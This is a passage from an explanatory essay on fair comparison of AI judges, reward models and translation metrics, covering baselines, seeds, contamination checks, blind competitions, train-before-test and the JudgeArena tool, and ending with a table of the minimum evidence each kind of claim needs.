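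One of Gehrmann's examples is a multilingual version of RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two translations. Its developers concluded that the hard items needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tested any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022, on those items.

| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
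|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The old metric wins on translations into Chinese, roughly ties for first on translations into German, and loses badly on translations into English. All twelve scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 items per column, so the 6-point win could be luck. But a metric this small takes very little compute to run, and a paper that left it out would have missed a serious competitor in two of the four columns.

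In a second experiment, Gehrmann tuned prompts for several general language models on validation data and had them judge whether news articles supported 7,793 summaries. The best model had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, while a metric fine-tuned on data from the same benchmark reached 0.59. Training on familiar data gave the metric an advantage, but anyone who has such data would still want to know that training a metric on it works better than prompting a much larger model.

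Gehrmann recommends testing new methods on the benchmarks of both reward model and metric research. Gehrmann also recommends that reward model researchers adopt metric research's handling of ties and its checks on whether scores are calibrated, and that metric researchers move to newer models when they appear, as reward model researchers do. Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge, partly because a reward model often encodes one organisation's policies on what to refuse, which makes a general ranking of reward models less meaningful.

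The rule that every table needs at least one current strong model is inferred from this advice and the cases of RIGHTDIFF and FairJudge, which beat models about two years old or older. "Current" could mean released within six months of submission. With a rule like this, readers would not have had to wonder whether those judges beat anything people still use.

### Equal data or compute, several seeds and a contamination check

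If the claim is about a method, the proposed judge and the baseline need the same base model and the same data or compute, which is roughly how Gundersen and colleagues define fairness. But even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if it uses only one budget, because the winner can change with the budget, as it did between majority voting and generative reward models. Testing at one small and one large budget would help, though nobody cited here formally requires it.

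This standard costs the most to meet because it requires training the baseline. Authors who can't afford that can still make a claim about their judge as a product.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired confidence intervals. These require no extra runs because they need only the verdicts on individual items, which any rerun produces. Publishing those verdicts would let later authors compute paired intervals against the same baseline without running it again.

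Running several seeds takes more compute, and three may be too few to establish a small lead. Malik and colleagues' two pairs of identical runs differed by about one point, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points for a single run. If two methods get three runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.55 points, so a one-point lead is less than two standard errors. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.3. An estimate from two pairs is very rough, but it gives an idea of how many runs are needed to support a claim of a one-point lead.

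On contamination, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language model developers should publish how much their training data overlap with the tests they report. Most don't, and outsiders can't measure the overlap directly without the training data. Researchers who propose a judge can at least check the data they added, both the questions and the responses, since nearly all of Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on new questions. For the base model and closed baselines, they will often have to report the overlap as unknown.

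Searching for shared word sequences is cheap. Retraining on the cleaned data, as the Skywork team did, costs much more.

### Blind submission

All of these rules leave the proposers in charge of their rivals' baselines. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and suggest that researchers enter their methods in a common competition. Machine translation has one of the longest-running examples. The metrics task at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), the source of the data in the discussion of ties, works roughly like this:

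1. The organisers collect new translations from many systems.
2. They send the source texts and translations to the teams that have developed metrics, with reference translations for the metrics that need them. The human ratings stay hidden.
3. Each team scores every translation, returns the scores and names its main entry.
4. Human raters evaluate the translations.
5. The organisers compare all the metrics with the human ratings under the same rules, and add well-known baselines that they have run themselves.

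Teams can tune on earlier years' ratings as much as they like, but they can't choose a configuration by its score on the new ratings. Every metric except the organisers' baselines also has a team that wants it to do well, so its tuning isn't left to a competitor.

No experiment has compared the same metrics under blind and open testing, so the evidence that blind testing works is indirect. The Kaggle competitions, which choose winners by their scores on hidden data, showed little overfitting. Dahl and colleagues note that computer vision researchers adopted neural networks only after these had won prominent competitions, even though others had argued for them in papers for years. That shows competitions can persuade researchers, but not that they compare methods fairly.

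Reward models could enter a similar competition. Gehrmann gives the example of BLEURT, a metric that its developers entered at WMT before other researchers tried it as a reward model. But a test like JudgeBench has only 350 pairs with checkable answers, so a team could work out the labels itself. To prevent this, the organisers would have to run the judges themselves instead of collecting verdicts, or use far more items. They would also have to fund new questions and labels every year.

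### Training every model before the test

A comparison can be unfair even when a contamination check finds no test data in the training sets, because one model has been trained for the task and the other hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they fine-tuned every model on the same training data for each task, both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

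They also checked that the adjustment removes an advantage they had created themselves. They trained some of the older models on the tasks, which put them about 9 and 22 points ahead of the same models without that training. After they trained both groups further on the same data, the leads fell to 0.6 points. This is stronger evidence than there is for most of the standards above.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the idea into a general procedure:

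1. Take a benchmark that has its own training data, and set some aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same training data, for five epochs at each of three learning rates.
3. Keep each model's best checkpoint according to the validation data.
4. Test all the models on the test data and rank them.

They did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. To see whether the rankings had become more consistent, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%.

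There are reasons to discount this result a little. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and if bigger models do better at everything after training, that alone will make the rankings agree. Two judges with 8 billion parameters each are a harder case because they don't differ in size. Also, none of the 24 benchmarks tests judges.

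For a judge paper, the procedure would mean fine-tuning every open model in the table on the same preference pairs. This is a suitable test of a claim about a base model or a training method, but not of a paper whose contribution is a better dataset, because giving every model the dataset removes the advantage the paper is about. It is also little help in choosing which judge to download today, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing remains the right way to measure readiness for use.

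### A version without training data

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can matter a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Even if every model gets the same preparation, someone still has to choose it.

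The alternative uses reinforcement learning in two steps. First, the model trains on one labelled example to learn what kind of answer the test requires. Then it answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards answers that match the majority. Training never uses the labels for these questions.

The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH500 test. The first column comes from the paper that introduced the trained version.

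| Model | Published score | Score after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Lead of the trained version | 49.4 | 5.8 |

On a larger set of Qwen models, the fine-tuned versions' average lead of 27 points almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel read this as a sign that much of the published gain came from familiarity with the task. That's plausible, and a strong argument for using the untrained base model as a baseline. But the "before" scores are copied, and the trained Llama version scores lower after the extra practice, which suggests the two evaluations differed. Hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning may also teach the base model more than the format. The safer conclusion is that the published training added little beyond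 what a model can get from one example and its own majority votes.

Researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves to check whether training on the test questions gave the models an unfair advantage. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

The two-step method is much faster than ordinary fine-tuning. For a very small model on GSM8K, direct testing took 19 minutes, the two-step method about two hours (6.6 times as long as direct testing), and fine-tuning more than ten hours (32 times as long).

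It can also fail badly. Without the first step, a model on a clinical diagnosis test learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because it was rewarded for agreeing with itself. A judge that favours the first response, or the longer one, could fail in the same way, because its majority vote would share the bias and training would strengthen it. Showing the judge each pair in both orders should help with the bias towards the first response, but not with the bias towards length. Wang and Heckel didn't test any judges, so someone would have to test the method on judges before relying on it.

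### Shared tools

Some unfairness comes from plain incompatibility, because each benchmark has its own code, prompt and scoring rule. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, offer one open-source program for four benchmarks that use AI judges to compare chatbots. A run goes through these steps:

1. The user names the benchmark, the two chatbots and the judge in a single command.
2. The program loads the questions and reuses stored responses, or generates new ones.
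3. The judge gives each response a score from 0 to 10, in one order or both.
4. The program turns the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ into a probability that B is better, $1/(1+e^{-0.3(s_B-s_A)})$. Scores of 6 and 8 give 65%.
5. It saves every verdict, along with the prompt, settings and software versions.

JudgeArena's default judge settings come from the search by Salinas and colleagues, and Salinas also worked on the program. JudgeArena can test judges against human votes too. The table shows some results on English questions from Chatbot Arena. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

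| Judge | Prompt | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | JudgeArena default | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | JudgeArena default | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.20) | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Arena-Hard | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.19) | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | JudgeArena default | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | AlpacaEval | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | $0.38 |
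| Skywork-Critic-70B | Its own | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | $0.74 |

A kappa of 0.17 is low, but the developers reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 questions themselves. For Gemini and GPT-5.4 nano, the tuned prompt barely changes agreement, though it more than halves the cost for Gemini. The common default is therefore reasonable, and it would give a proposed judge little advantage over these older prompts on this kind of data. The one fine-tuned judge in the table is from 2024, while the models it is compared with are from 2026, so shared software doesn't prevent a comparison with an old model.

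Lushtaku and colleagues admit that a user could tune the judge's settings to make a favourite method look good. To address this, they rely on the default configuration and the saved record, which others can inspect. They don't address contamination, but they do warn that scores from different versions of the program won't be comparable, so authors should rerun every baseline instead of copying scores from an earlier table.

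If everyone uses the same four benchmarks and the same default judge, developers will end up tuning to them, as they may have done with RewardBench. Gehrmann makes a similar argument against relying on a few benchmarks.

### Defaults, closed models and small budgets

There is a good argument for testing baselines at their defaults when the claim is about a product, since most users never tune anything. But the proposed judge then needs a default too, with one prompt and one threshold for all the benchmarks in the paper, which is a real constraint. Dahl and colleagues looked for the single setting of each of four training algorithms that did least badly across eight tasks. Even that setting was at least 17% worse, in relative terms, than the best setting for one of the tasks.

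Closed models are harder to compare fairly because many providers don't allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the provider's fault, which may be true but still leaves researchers unable to tune the model. Putting worked examples in the closed model's prompt, as Seo and colleagues did with their fact-checkers, is a partial substitute. A paper can then report the closed model's results as those of a rival product and use open models to support its claim about the method.

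The cost objection is weaker for prompts than for training. Trying 20 prompts on 350 pairs in both orders takes 14,000 judgements, which cost about $3.50 at JudgeArena's price for Gemma 4 31B. Long responses or written reasoning would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but a student could still afford it. A leading closed model costs far more per judgement, so a small group might compare prompts on 100 pairs and run only the best one on the full test.

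A research group that can't afford matched training runs at 8 billion parameters can do them on a much smaller model, as Lin and colleagues did, and say that the result may not hold at larger sizes. Benchmark maintainers could help by running strong baselines once, with a proper search, and publishing the verdict on every item. It seems wasteful for each research group to pay to run the same baselines again, or to copy a bad number because it can't afford to rerun them.

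### The least evidence for each kind of claim

Few papers need all of these standards. The table below lists the minimum for each claim, synthesized from the evidence in the earlier sections. Every claim also requires that nobody chose settings on the test set, and that the paper reports tuning budgets, paired intervals and a contamination check.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This judge is more accurate than that one as released" | A rerun of both as users would receive them, on the same items and under the same scoring rule |
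| "This is the best judge available" | The same, plus recent specialised judges and at least one current strong model with a prompt search on validation data |
| "This judge works without tuning" | One fixed prompt and threshold for each model across several datasets |
| "This judge separates good responses from bad ones more reliably" | A measure that needs no threshold, or thresholds tuned the same way for every model |
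| "Our training improved the base model" | The untrained base model with the same prompt, format and number of samples, and a scoring program that reads both models' answers |
| "Our training method is better" | A rival method with the same base model, data and a comparable search, and enough seeds for the size of the lead |
| "Our training data are better" | The same base model and method with each dataset, on tests that neither dataset's makers tuned to |
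| "Our judge is more efficient" | Accuracy at equal total compute, for a small and a large budget, with majority voting as a baseline where answers can be matched |
| "Our reward model trains better chatbots" | Chatbots trained from the same starting model and prompts with each reward model, and graded by people or by a judge that took no part in the training |
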